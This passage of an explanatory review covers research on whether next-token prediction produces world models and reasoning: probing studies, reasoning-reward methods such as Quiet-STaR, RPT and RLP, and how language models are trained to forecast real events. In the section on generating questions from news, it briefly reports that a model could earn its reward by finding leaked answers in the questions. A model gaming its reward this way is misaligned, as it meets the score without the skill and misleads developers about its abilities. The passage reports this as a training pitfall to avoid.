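The same method gave a discouraging result for Othello. The researchers gave boards random labels of 0 or 1, trained copies of a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether the copies gave the same label to different move orders that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network that had learned to predict moves scored 0.703, and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained network also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. Its original training had rewarded it only for telling apart boards with different legal moves.

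But in another experiment in the same work, the network trained to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy at identifying which colour had more discs on the board, compared with 75.4% for a network without that training. Predicting moves had taught the network something reusable about the board, even if it didn't generalise from a handful of examples as a player would.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

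Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code. The network therefore had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map of space, it could hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

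Liu and colleagues trained networks on plain coordinates instead, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the dimensions less well.

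The network with the longer history also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two networks on accuracy would therefore have picked the Keplerian network, which is some evidence against the idea that better prediction brings deeper understanding.

The experiment was easier than the original in one respect, since the central star pulled equally strongly in every system, so the network never had to infer a mass. Liu and colleagues only speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in truly unfamiliar situations.

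### A correct map and a lost driver

A model can also fail when the situation changes even though it has learned the right structure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), earlier work by Vafa and others, tested models that predict a taxi's turns through Manhattan. The best model, trained on random walks through the streets, reached its destination 99% of the time. Its success rate fell to 74% when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with random legal ones. The street map they reconstructed from its outputs looked nothing like Manhattan, and they concluded that the model had not learned the city's map.

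Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activity to "move" the taxi to another intersection near its goal. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn was correct for the new position in more than half of the trials.

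Beckmann and colleagues blame the errors on the model losing track of its position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the model's internal space, so their signals interfere. Late in a long ride that is still far from its goal, the signal for the current position weakens, and the model makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test data. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under a harsher form of detour rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

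So a failed test doesn't prove that a model has learned only shortcuts. But this is only limited reassurance for anyone relying on its predictions, because the map was least dependable in the situations where training helped least.

### Likely answers and correct ones

Ordinary language models also mix skill with shortcuts. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) hypothesized that, because these models learn by predicting internet text, they would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

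The steps for decoding a simple cipher are the same whether or not the message makes sense. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). Much of its apparent decoding skill therefore depended on knowing what sentences usually look like.

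OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was among the first models trained specifically to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that o1 did better than earlier models but still made more mistakes, and needed more reasoning, when the example or the task was improbable. Reasoning training had reduced the problem without removing it. This appears to be the latest test of the effect on a reasoning model, but o1 is now old, and the result doesn't show how much of the problem remains in current systems.

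When evidence is ambiguous, a good forecaster should favour the likely answer. This becomes a fault when the evidence determines the answer, as it does in a cipher, and the model still favours a more familiar one.

### Forecasters without language

Numerical forecasters show most clearly that a system can predict accurately without being able to reason generally. *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025) describes GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark for general-purpose time-series models, which has 97 tasks and more than 144,000 series from fields such as energy, healthcare, transport and sales. The leading models forecast these series without having trained on them. But they take in and produce only numbers, so they have no way to follow an argument or answer a question.

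*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) reports that a generic transformer, the type of network behind language models, matches the best specialised designs on the forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval if its developers train it well. Such a model differs from a chatbot largely in what it learned to predict, not in its architecture.

Training a model to work with text and numbers together can make it worse at forecasting. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a model that handles both text and time series. After an added training stage that included some documents mixing the two, the model got better at tasks that combine them, but its forecasting error rose from 0.690 to 0.754, on a scale where 1 is the error of repeating the last season's values.

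Weather models are a harder case, because they may understand a good deal about their subject. Weather centres already use AI models in their operations, as *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes. These models learn from past weather rather than from equations of atmospheric motion, so record-breaking weather is a good test of whether they have learned more than familiar patterns. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes the first global assessment, by Zhang and others, which found that AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), the error grew roughly in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

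*Beyond the record* objects that this assessment covered only models that give a single forecast rather than a range of probabilities. Suppose that, given the evidence, tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 38°C or 42°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 40°C, which will look too low every time if researchers check only the days that reached 42°C. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* reports that AI models that give probabilities beat conventional models at forecasting record-breaking heat. That result dates from October 2026, and the dispute is probably not over.

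Predicting climate is a harder test than predicting a record hot day, because it requires working out how the atmosphere would respond to conditions nobody has observed. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes this as an open challenge for AI and adds that AI weather models still depend on physics-based models for their data and starting conditions.

Even a weather model that passed all these tests would have a world model only of the atmosphere, and couldn't estimate who will win an election. So neither accurate prediction nor a real understanding of one subject implies general reasoning. The breadth of what a system predicts also matters, and that includes the kinds of task as well as the topics. GIFT-Eval covers topics from hospitals to electricity grids, but every task in it is to continue a series of numbers. Event forecasting avoids this limitation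 in principle, because its questions are in ordinary language and can draw on many kinds of knowledge.

### Whether varied data removes shortcuts

Defenders of prediction training can reply that shortcuts work only when the training data is narrow. A shortcut that works for one kind of case fails on another, so a model that has to predict everything will eventually predict better if it learns how things work.

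Kawata and colleagues proved a version of this for their trigger task. The shortcut never fails in their training data, because the answer is always in the middle of the string. Surprisingly, varying the length of the strings still keeps the network from relying on it. The network has to learn the middle separately for each length (position 7 in a string of 13, position 17 in a string of 33), so each string reinforces only the rule for its own length, while strings of every length reinforce the rule of finding the earlier trigger.

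The measure of variety is

R = max(q/ℓ) / Σ(q/ℓ)

where ℓ is the amount of filler before each trigger, q is the share of training strings with that amount, and the sum runs over all amounts. If ℓ is always the same, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 14, R is about 0.17. Below a threshold the network learns the general rule, and above a slightly higher one it learns the shortcut. Both thresholds fall as the number of different trigger symbols grows. The proof covers a one-layer network and a simplified training method, but Kawata and colleagues observed a similar switch in experiments with ordinary training.

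The Manhattan models fit this pattern. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, one trained on random walks and the other on rides that roughly followed the shortest route. The researchers could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections inside the random-walk network and 17.1% inside the other. In the earlier experiments, a model trained on near-shortest routes reached its destination 96% of the time, but only 3% when random detours replaced a tenth of its turns. Detours at that rate did not affect the random-walk model.

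Robotics experiments show similar results under less controlled conditions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), robots that had relied entirely on an irrelevant cue, the camera's viewpoint, stopped doing so once their training data was varied enough. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), a model that predicts video along with the robot's actions scored 50% on generalisation after training on 500 hours of varied data, compared with 33% after 500 hours of repetitive data. But large models that produce actions without predicting video made no progress on the varied data.

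A bigger model doesn't make up for narrow data either, at least in small experiments. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained models on tasks that each correspond to a direction in space, and limited how widely those directions spread. Once the spread reached about 120 degrees, the models could also handle tasks outside that range, and adding layers didn't change the threshold.

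The orbit experiment shows that varied training data also needs cases where a simple shortcut fails. Its 10 million sequences covered a wide range of masses, distances and orbital shapes, but the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A network that only continued ellipses would have made no mistakes for training to correct, and another 10 million such orbits would not have changed that. Forecasting questions have the same weakness if "probably not" is a good answer to nearly all of them, because adding more such questions does little to teach a model when that answer is wrong.

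## Rewarding models for reasoning before they predict text

The networks in the Othello and orbit experiments had to predict immediately, with a fixed amount of computation for each prediction. A language model can instead write out its reasoning before it predicts. Since 2024, several teams have trained language models to do this on text, rewarding them when the reasoning helps to predict what comes next. This training includes no examples of good reasoning, so it is the most direct test of whether a reward for prediction alone can produce reasoning.

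### Quiet-STaR

The idea grew out of the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method in which a model writes out reasoning for questions with known answers, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. STaR needs a collection of questions, but *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to any text by treating the next words in the text as the answer.

The model, Mistral 7B, writes several short "thoughts" after each token. A small extra network sets the relative weight of the predictions made with and without a thought. Training rewards thoughts that make the next few real tokens more probable than the average thought at that point does, so the model becomes more likely to produce them. In a chemistry text, for example, the model wrote out part of the reaction that forms magnesium nitride, which helped it predict that the next step was to heat the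 metal.

Writing out thoughts lets a model split a hard problem into smaller steps, which helps because a real network can do only a limited amount of computation per token. The thoughts contain no information that isn't already in the text or the model, and Zelikman and colleagues note that an optimal language model would gain nothing from them.

After training on web pages with a lot of mathematics, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The model had not trained on either test. Its predictions of the average token hardly improved, and most of the gains were on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem. One would expect this if very little of the loss on text depends on reasoning.

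The 5.9% is for answers given immediately, and it understates what the original model could do. When the model was asked to think step by step and its answer was chosen by majority vote over eight attempts, it solved 40.6% of a sample of 128 GSM8K problems. Quiet-STaR raised that to 47.7%.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, reduced the reward to whether the model's prediction was right or wrong. They called their method Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT).

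Training starts with a passage cut off at some token. In one example, a lesson on vectors has explained the formulas and breaks off after "we can go over some". The model writes eight separate chains of reasoning about what comes next, each ending in a prediction. Here it listed "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates, and wrote that teaching material often gives steps or examples after formulas. A program compares each prediction with the real text and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Chains that score above the average of the eight become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are weighted +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that token.

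Unlike the logarithmic score, this reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it depends only on which token the model names.

Dong and colleagues present the method as a way to use any text, but they trained on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions, and kept only the tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. They also started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They acknowledge both limitations. The experiment therefore can't show that predicting general text produces reasoning, or that the reward can produce reasoning in a model that lacks it.

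On new problems from the same collection, the model trained with RPT correctly predicted 45.11% of the easiest group of tokens and 23.75% of the hardest. The original model got 41.60% and 20.43% when it predicted directly, but only 3.31% and 1.41% when it reasoned first, so RPT mostly stopped the reasoning from making predictions worse. The comparison lacks a copy of the model trained on the same maths text in the ordinary way, and some of the remaining gain of about 3 points may come from familiarity with that kind of text.

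The improvement on other tests was modest. With reasoning switched on in both cases, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level one. On MMLU-Pro, maths rose by 5.5 points while economics fell by 3. The paper's text also gives leads of 7 and about 22 points over a model more than twice the size, but its table shows leads of 1.8 and 14.6. The larger model answered without reasoning in that comparison.

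Dong and colleagues then gave the models ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The original model's score rose from 51.2% to 52.7% and the RPT model's from 56.3% to 58.3%, so the RPT model kept its lead, though the test had only 200 questions. A copy that had continued ordinary next-token training on the maths text scored 10.7% before this stage and 13.0% after it. That copy is a weak baseline, because ordinary training had evidently disrupted its habit of reasoning.

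Later work gives RPT mixed support. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that RPT "does not substantially outperform the base model" at predicting tokens. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapted RPT to a model that repeats its internal computation instead of writing out thoughts, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 81.76% to 85.36%.

### RLP

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, work led by NVIDIA, measured how much a thought helps instead of checking whether the final guess is right. The reward is

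r = log₂ p(token | context, thought) − log₂ p̄(token | context)

where "token" is the one that really came next, p is the model's probability for it after writing the thought, and p̄ is the probability without any thought. The second probability comes from a running average of the model's recent versions, which changes slowly enough to be a stable point of comparison. With logarithms to base 2, the reward is in bits.

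On the last page of Sutskever's detective novel, just before the murderer's name, a model might give the right name a probability of 1/8 without thinking. If a thought based on the clues raises this to 1/2, its reward is −1 − (−3) = 2 bits. If a different thought, based on a false alibi, lowers the probability from 1/8 to 1/16, its reward is −4 − (−3) = −1 bit. RPT would give the first thought no reward if the model then happened to guess the wrong name.

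Training compares thoughts written at the same point. With G thoughts, each one's push is

A = G/(G − 1) × (r − average r)

so these two get +3 and −3. A thought that makes the prediction worse can still get a positive push if the others were worse still. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the reduction in log loss that the thoughts bring, so RLP pursues the same objective as ordinary pre-training. But it adjusts only the model's tendency to write particular thoughts, with no direct push towards the right token.

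Writing thoughts at every position would take a lot of computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose one random token per document and had the model write 16 thoughts there. They applied RLP to two models and then gave every version the same post-training, which consisted of worked examples of reasoning followed by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The table shows average percentage scores on maths and science tests.

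| Model and training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| The same, plus ordinary training on RLP's text | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| The same, plus RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, ordinary pre-training | 42.81 | 65.31 |
| The same, with RLP near the end | 61.32 | 68.09 |

The paper divides the sum of five maths scores by six, so its Qwen averages are about 2 points too low. Correcting this changes the gaps by half a point at most.

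The Nemotron result is striking because the RLP version trained on 250 million tokens in this way, while the ordinary version trained on about 200 billion more tokens of text. But the average counts the science tests twice, once for the model's most probable answers and once for randomly sampled ones, and most of the gain came from multiple-choice science tests on which the ordinary version had scored surprisingly low. It scored 25.25% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. The maths score rose only from 61.38% to 65.33%, and the score on one maths competition, AMC23, fell from 70.63% to 57.19%.

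A short course of post-training raised the ordinary version's GPQA score to 41.41%, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 54.12% to 73.55%. Some reasoning examples and maths problems are unlikely to have taught it that much science. The model probably already had a good deal of the knowledge but wasn't using it in its answers, and RLP had probably fixed part of the same problem earlier. Both versions improved with post-training, but RLP's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, and on the sampled science answers the ordinary version moved ahead, 66.86% to 64.83%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless write that RLP's gains "compound" with post-training. On Qwen, RLP's lead over ordinary training fell from 5.2 points to 2.6.

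RLP uses far more computation per document than ordinary training, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran a comparison at roughly equal compute. Qwen3-1.7B trained with RLP on 170 million tokens averaged 43.36%, excluding one maths competition. A copy given ordinary training on 6 billion tokens from the same collection averaged 38.04%, and the model with neither averaged 34.19%. This is the best evidence that the reward itself helps, but they didn't post-train the 6-billion-token copy, and RLP's leads in the other comparisons shrank after post-training.

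They also compared RLP with RPT on the same small model. RLP scored 43.35% and RPT 41.69% when both trained on the same text; at equal compute, RLP scored 42.86% and RPT 35.68%. RPT's 41.69% also shows that a right-or-wrong reward can improve a model that hasn't first learned from a reasoning model's outputs. In the largest test, on Qwen3-14B-Base, RLP raised the average from 60.66% to 65.00%, but that test didn't compare RLP with ordinary training on the same text.

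### How much depends on the text

Quiet-STaR worked less well when trained on more varied web text. Its GSM8K score rose to 8.1% instead of 10.9%, and its CommonsenseQA score to 42.6% instead of 47.2%. RLP was less sensitive to the choice of training text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on each of six collections, including academic papers, maths textbooks and web material, and the average score was always between 41.43% and 43.36%. The web material was question-and-answer pairs drawn from web pages, which are closer to exam questions than most of the internet. Even so, the result weakens the objection that RLP works only on mathematics.

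The subject of the training text made little difference. Training on science text alone raised the maths average to 49.17%, slightly more than the 48.23% reached with maths text alone. This makes more sense if the model learned a general habit of working things out in writing, which any text with enough reasoning can encourage. If RLP mainly taught new skills, maths text should have raised the maths average more.

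The model's earlier training data seems to matter more. *PRISM* (2026) studied mid-training, in which developers train a model on a concentrated mix of maths, code and science text before reinforcement learning. Mid-training raised average scores by 14 to 18 points, and reinforcement learning added another 8 to 12. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning left most models near zero on AIME, a hard maths competition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved Qwen but failed on Llama, whose training data had contained less reasoning. These experiments rewarded correct answers, but rewarding text prediction also depends on earlier training. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), which rewards a model for predicting whole sentences, had to teach its base model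 to follow instructions before that training could begin.

### Whether the reward creates reasoning or brings it out

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces occasionally. If a model finds a useful line of reasoning once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 will contain it about 1.6% of the time, and the other batches won't teach the model to use it. Partial credit like RLP's helps because a thought can earn a reward for getting part of the way. Over many rounds, small improvements could in principle add up to reasoning that the original model would never have written, so it is hard to separate creating new reasoning from bringing out what the model could already do.

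The small amount of training suggests that RLP brings out a reasoning ability the model already had. In the comparison at equal compute, RLP trained for 200 steps of 512 documents, or 102,400 rewarded tokens. That is very little to learn reasoning from, compared with the trillions of tokens in pre-training.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives a more detailed explanation, again for models rewarded for correct answers. On maths problems, the models before and after reinforcement learning differed most in the first two tokens of their responses. After that, they predicted much the same continuations when given the same preceding text. When the researchers forced the original model to begin with the opening words that reinforcement learning favours, it recovered most of the gain in accuracy without further training, so it evidently had much of the ability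 already.

Reinforcement learning can make some abilities harder to reach. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) had an earlier version of a model write the first half of a solution and the final version finish it. Given eight or more attempts at hard problems, this method found solutions that the final version rarely found alone. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess to study pre-training and reinforcement learning together. A model's loss after pre-training predicted how well it played after reinforcement learning, and weakly pre-trained models gained little from reinforcement learning. On harder positions, reinforcement learning sometimes made wrong moves more likely.

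Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning may do more than choose among abilities a model already has, at least on problems with checkable answers. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model with 1 billion parameters at various points in its pre-training. This improved GSM8K scores after as few as 4 billion tokens of pre-training, although some of the early runs failed to improve. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning did better than training on worked solutions when the model had one attempt per problem, and equally well with 8 or 32 attempts. In *PRISM*, one model gradually learned to solve problems it had at first never solved.

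The earliest test of RLP itself is harder to interpret. After 4 trillion tokens of pre-training, a fifth of the full amount, 1 billion tokens of RLP raised a Nemotron model's GSM8K score from 29.56% to 81.42%. Its MMLU score rose from 11.59% to 13.10%, but both scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give its answers in the expected form, and the GSM8K score might have risen partly because RLP fixed a similar problem.

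These rewards seem mostly to bring out reasoning that pre-training had already made possible. This still gives some support to prediction training, since pre-training consists of prediction. But the pre-training text was full of reasoning written by people, which the models could imitate. Testing the stronger idea, that a model would invent reasoning because it helps prediction, would require a model that had seen few examples of reasoning. None of the three methods has been tested on such a model. Zelikman and colleagues named training from scratch as an open question in 2024.

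### From text to events

All three methods were tested on questions with definite answers, none of them about future events. In a worked maths solution, the next token often follows from the text before it, so enough reasoning can make it nearly certain. Election results don't follow from earlier articles in this way. A forecast of an event can at least be checked objectively against what happens. Predictions of ordinary text have no such check, which is why *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls the reward for them a "pseudo-reward".

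The reward for good reasoning about an event is also smaller and less reliable. Suppose a model would give an event a 50% chance without thinking, and careful reasoning brings it to the true probability of 30%. Under RLP's formula, the thought earns 0.49 bits if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.74 bits if it does. Its average reward is 0.12 bits, compared with 2 bits for solving the murder, and training will penalise it three times in ten. Writing more thoughts about the same event doesn't solve this, because they are all scored against the same outcome. If the event happens, a careless thought that ended at 90% gets the largest reward. Only training on many more events can average out this luck, and events are much harder to get than tokens.

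## How models are trained to forecast real events

To train a model to forecast real events, developers ask it about events after its knowledge cutoff and give it evidence from before those events. They then score its forecasts and update the model to make higher-scoring forecasts more likely.

Chandak and colleagues documented each step of this process in building OpenForecaster. They started with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. They trained it on events up to April 2025, the month Qwen3 was released, and tested it on events from May to August 2025. Because Qwen3's knowledge cutoff is unclear, the model may already have known how some of the training events turned out. It could then earn the reward by remembering those outcomes, which would make the training less useful but wouldn't inflate the results on later events.

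### Making questions from the news

The questions people write for prediction markets are too few for training, mostly have yes/no answers, and are concentrated on certain subjects at each site, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. Chandak and colleagues instead generated questions from news articles, starting with 248,321 in English from June 2023 to April 2025, about three quarters of them from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. One language model, DeepSeek-v3, wrote three questions about the events in each article, with background, a deadline, rules for settling the question and the answer. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked the questions.

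| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 744,963 |
| The article clearly settles the answer | 295,274 |
| Only the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers rewritten or discarded | 150,500 |
| Numerical answers discarded | 62,279 |
| Only events resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The training set cost about $2,200 to make. To check its quality, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the questions with their source articles, and it answered 95% correctly. About 65% of the answers are names of people or places, so the model being trained gets a lot of practice at working out who or where, but none at estimating quantities.

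DeepSeek-v3 had access to the answer when it wrote each question, and more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, even though the instructions forbade this. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote the passages that gave away the answer, and a simple text search found the cases it missed.

When Chandak and colleagues skipped this step and trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks edited out improved it, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the work, attributes the damage to shortcuts. If questions often contain their own answers, a model can earn its reward by finding them there, which doesn't help it forecast real events.

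Another way to prevent such leaks is to write the question before looking up the outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated yes/no questions using only articles published before a chosen date. A separate model with access to later articles then determined what had happened, and the researchers discarded any question it couldn't settle with high confidence. Questions written this way can't reveal the outcome, but that model's mistakes add some wrong answers to the training data.

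### Supplying evidence from before the event

A model with no news from after its training cutoff would be at a great disadvantage, so developers add news articles to the question. Even with a date limit, an ordinary search engine can leak information about the outcome, because publishers update old articles and the ranking of results can reflect what later turned out to be important.

OpenForecaster draws on a fixed archive of monthly news snapshots. Its software splits the articles into passages of 512 tokens and puts the five most relevant passages in the prompt. It uses only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date, partly because newspapers sometimes report an event late. This makes the task harder than real forecasting, where the latest news is often the most useful. The passages still raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across the models tested, and adding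 more than five made little difference. During training, Chandak and colleagues randomly varied the number of passages from none to five so that the model would learn to cope with any amount.

### Scoring the forecasts

For each question, OpenForecaster writes eight responses, each with its own reasoning, answer and probability. A small model judges whether each answer matches the true one, allowing for different forms of the same name. Chandak and colleagues used a different judge for testing, so that learning the first judge's quirks couldn't raise OpenForecaster's test scores.

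They compared three rewards. The first gave 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Under this reward the stated probability has no effect, and the model's confidence became so unreliable that its average Brier score fell below zero, the score for always stating no confidence. (Higher is better on this version of the Brier score.)

The second reward was the Brier score alone. Training on it improved both accuracy and calibration, but the trained model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, on about 40% of samples. This happened because, on hard questions, the score barely rewards a serious attempt more than "Unknown". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores an average of 0.05², or 0.0025, even if the model states its confidence perfectly, while "Unknown" scores 0.

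Chandak and colleagues chose the sum of the two rewards. The same guess now gets an average reward of 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525, 21 times as much as before. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point for a right answer doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by stating its confidence truthfully.

For yes/no questions, developers usually choose either the ordinary Brier score or the logarithmic score. Both are proper, but the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If a model gives an event a 0.1% chance and it happens, the logarithmic score is −6.9, while a reward based on the Brier score cannot fall below −1. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that the Brier score made its training more stable, possibly for this reason. Turtel and colleagues used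 the logarithmic score but limited the model's probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

### Why the standard update causes overconfidence

Most of these projects update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Like RPT and RLP, GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question. The standard version then divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Developers have to remove this division for forecasting because it undoes the effect of a proper scoring rule.

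Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model samples two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better.

| | Event happens (70%) | It doesn't (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Push on 0.9 without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Push on 0.9 with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

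The raw rewards favour the correct forecast of 0.7, which earns 0.04 more on average than 0.9. The forecast of 0.9 earns the higher reward 70% of the time, but when it earns the lower one, the gap is four times as large. With only two forecasts, the standard deviation is half the difference between their rewards, so dividing by it turns every higher reward into +1 and every lower one into −1. This removes the size of the gap, so the overconfident forecast averages +0.4 and training pushes the model towards it. If the next pair were 0.9 and 0.99, then 0.99 would get the same push, and so on towards certainty.

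With larger groups the bias is less crude, but it doesn't disappear. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out its form for yes/no outcomes, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In a very large group, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as replacing the true probability π with

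π′ = (π/σ₁) / (π/σ₁ + (1 − π)/σ₀)

where σ₁ is the spread of the group's rewards if the event happens and σ₀ is the spread if it doesn't. When the forecasts cluster closely around 0.7, σ₀ is about 7/3 times σ₁, because the Brier score changes faster the further a forecast is from the outcome. Training then pulls the model towards 0.845 instead of 0.7. Once its forecasts cluster there, the spreads change and the target moves to 0.927, then to 0.967.

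Bereket and Leskovec's experiments showed the same drift. They trained a very simple model to predict outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With the division, the model gave the lowest possible forecast, 1%, to categories with a true probability below 50%, and the highest, 99%, to those above. Removing the division reduced its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.239 to 0.002. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene experiments, the same change reduced the error from 0.292 to 0.036. The division had little effect in either experiment on how often the model was on the right side of 50%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

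This effect also appears in forecasts of real events. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes a model trained with the division that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. On the question of whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, its reasoning put the chance at "almost zero" and its forecast was 0.000. For a model trained without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. But this model sometimes switched to Chinese mid-sentence or produced gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for both.

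### Results with prepared evidence

In the earliest of these projects, developers gathered the evidence for each question before training, and the model learned only to forecast from it. Lightning Rod Labs, a company with its own system for generating forecasting questions, carried out two of them, the first with researchers at Stanford and the London School of Economics and the second alone. The table shows their results as ordinary Brier scores, where lower is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

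| Work and model | Test questions | Before training | After training | Larger or rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a 14-billion-parameter model | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) |
| Turtel and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| The same | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |

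The score of 0.190 in the first row comes from combining seven forecasts per question. The market price at the time scored 0.151, so training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation that bet on one share per question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39.

The improvement in the second row is larger, but the untrained model's Brier score of 0.247 was hardly better than answering 50% every time. Training also reduced its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104, so some of the gain probably came from correcting the model's confidence, which doesn't require better judgement about events. Qwen3 may also have already known the outcomes of some test events, because the test forecasts start in February 2025, two months before its release. That is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the untrained model had the same knowledge.

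Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions about whether something would happen by a certain date. For each question, the model described several scenarios, each with a weight and a range of possible dates for the event, and software used these to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. On questions from Metaculus's AI benchmark for the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The improvement is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69% on every question.

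Mantic's search software prepared a research summary for each question. Thinking Machines reports that training improved the score by 7 points with those summaries and the scenario tools, but by only 3 points without them. The trained model also made different errors from other models, and the best combination of five forecasts used two from it and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so some come after the test questions. Evidence supplied with these later questions could have revealed how earlier test questions turned out. The Lightning Rod Labs projects avoided this risk by making all test forecasts later than the training ones.

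Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on 302 questions from five news outlets that they hadn't used for training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size, and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though other large models were more accurate. On 86 questions from FutureX, it had the highest accuracy of any model tested. On 449 Metaculus questions, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

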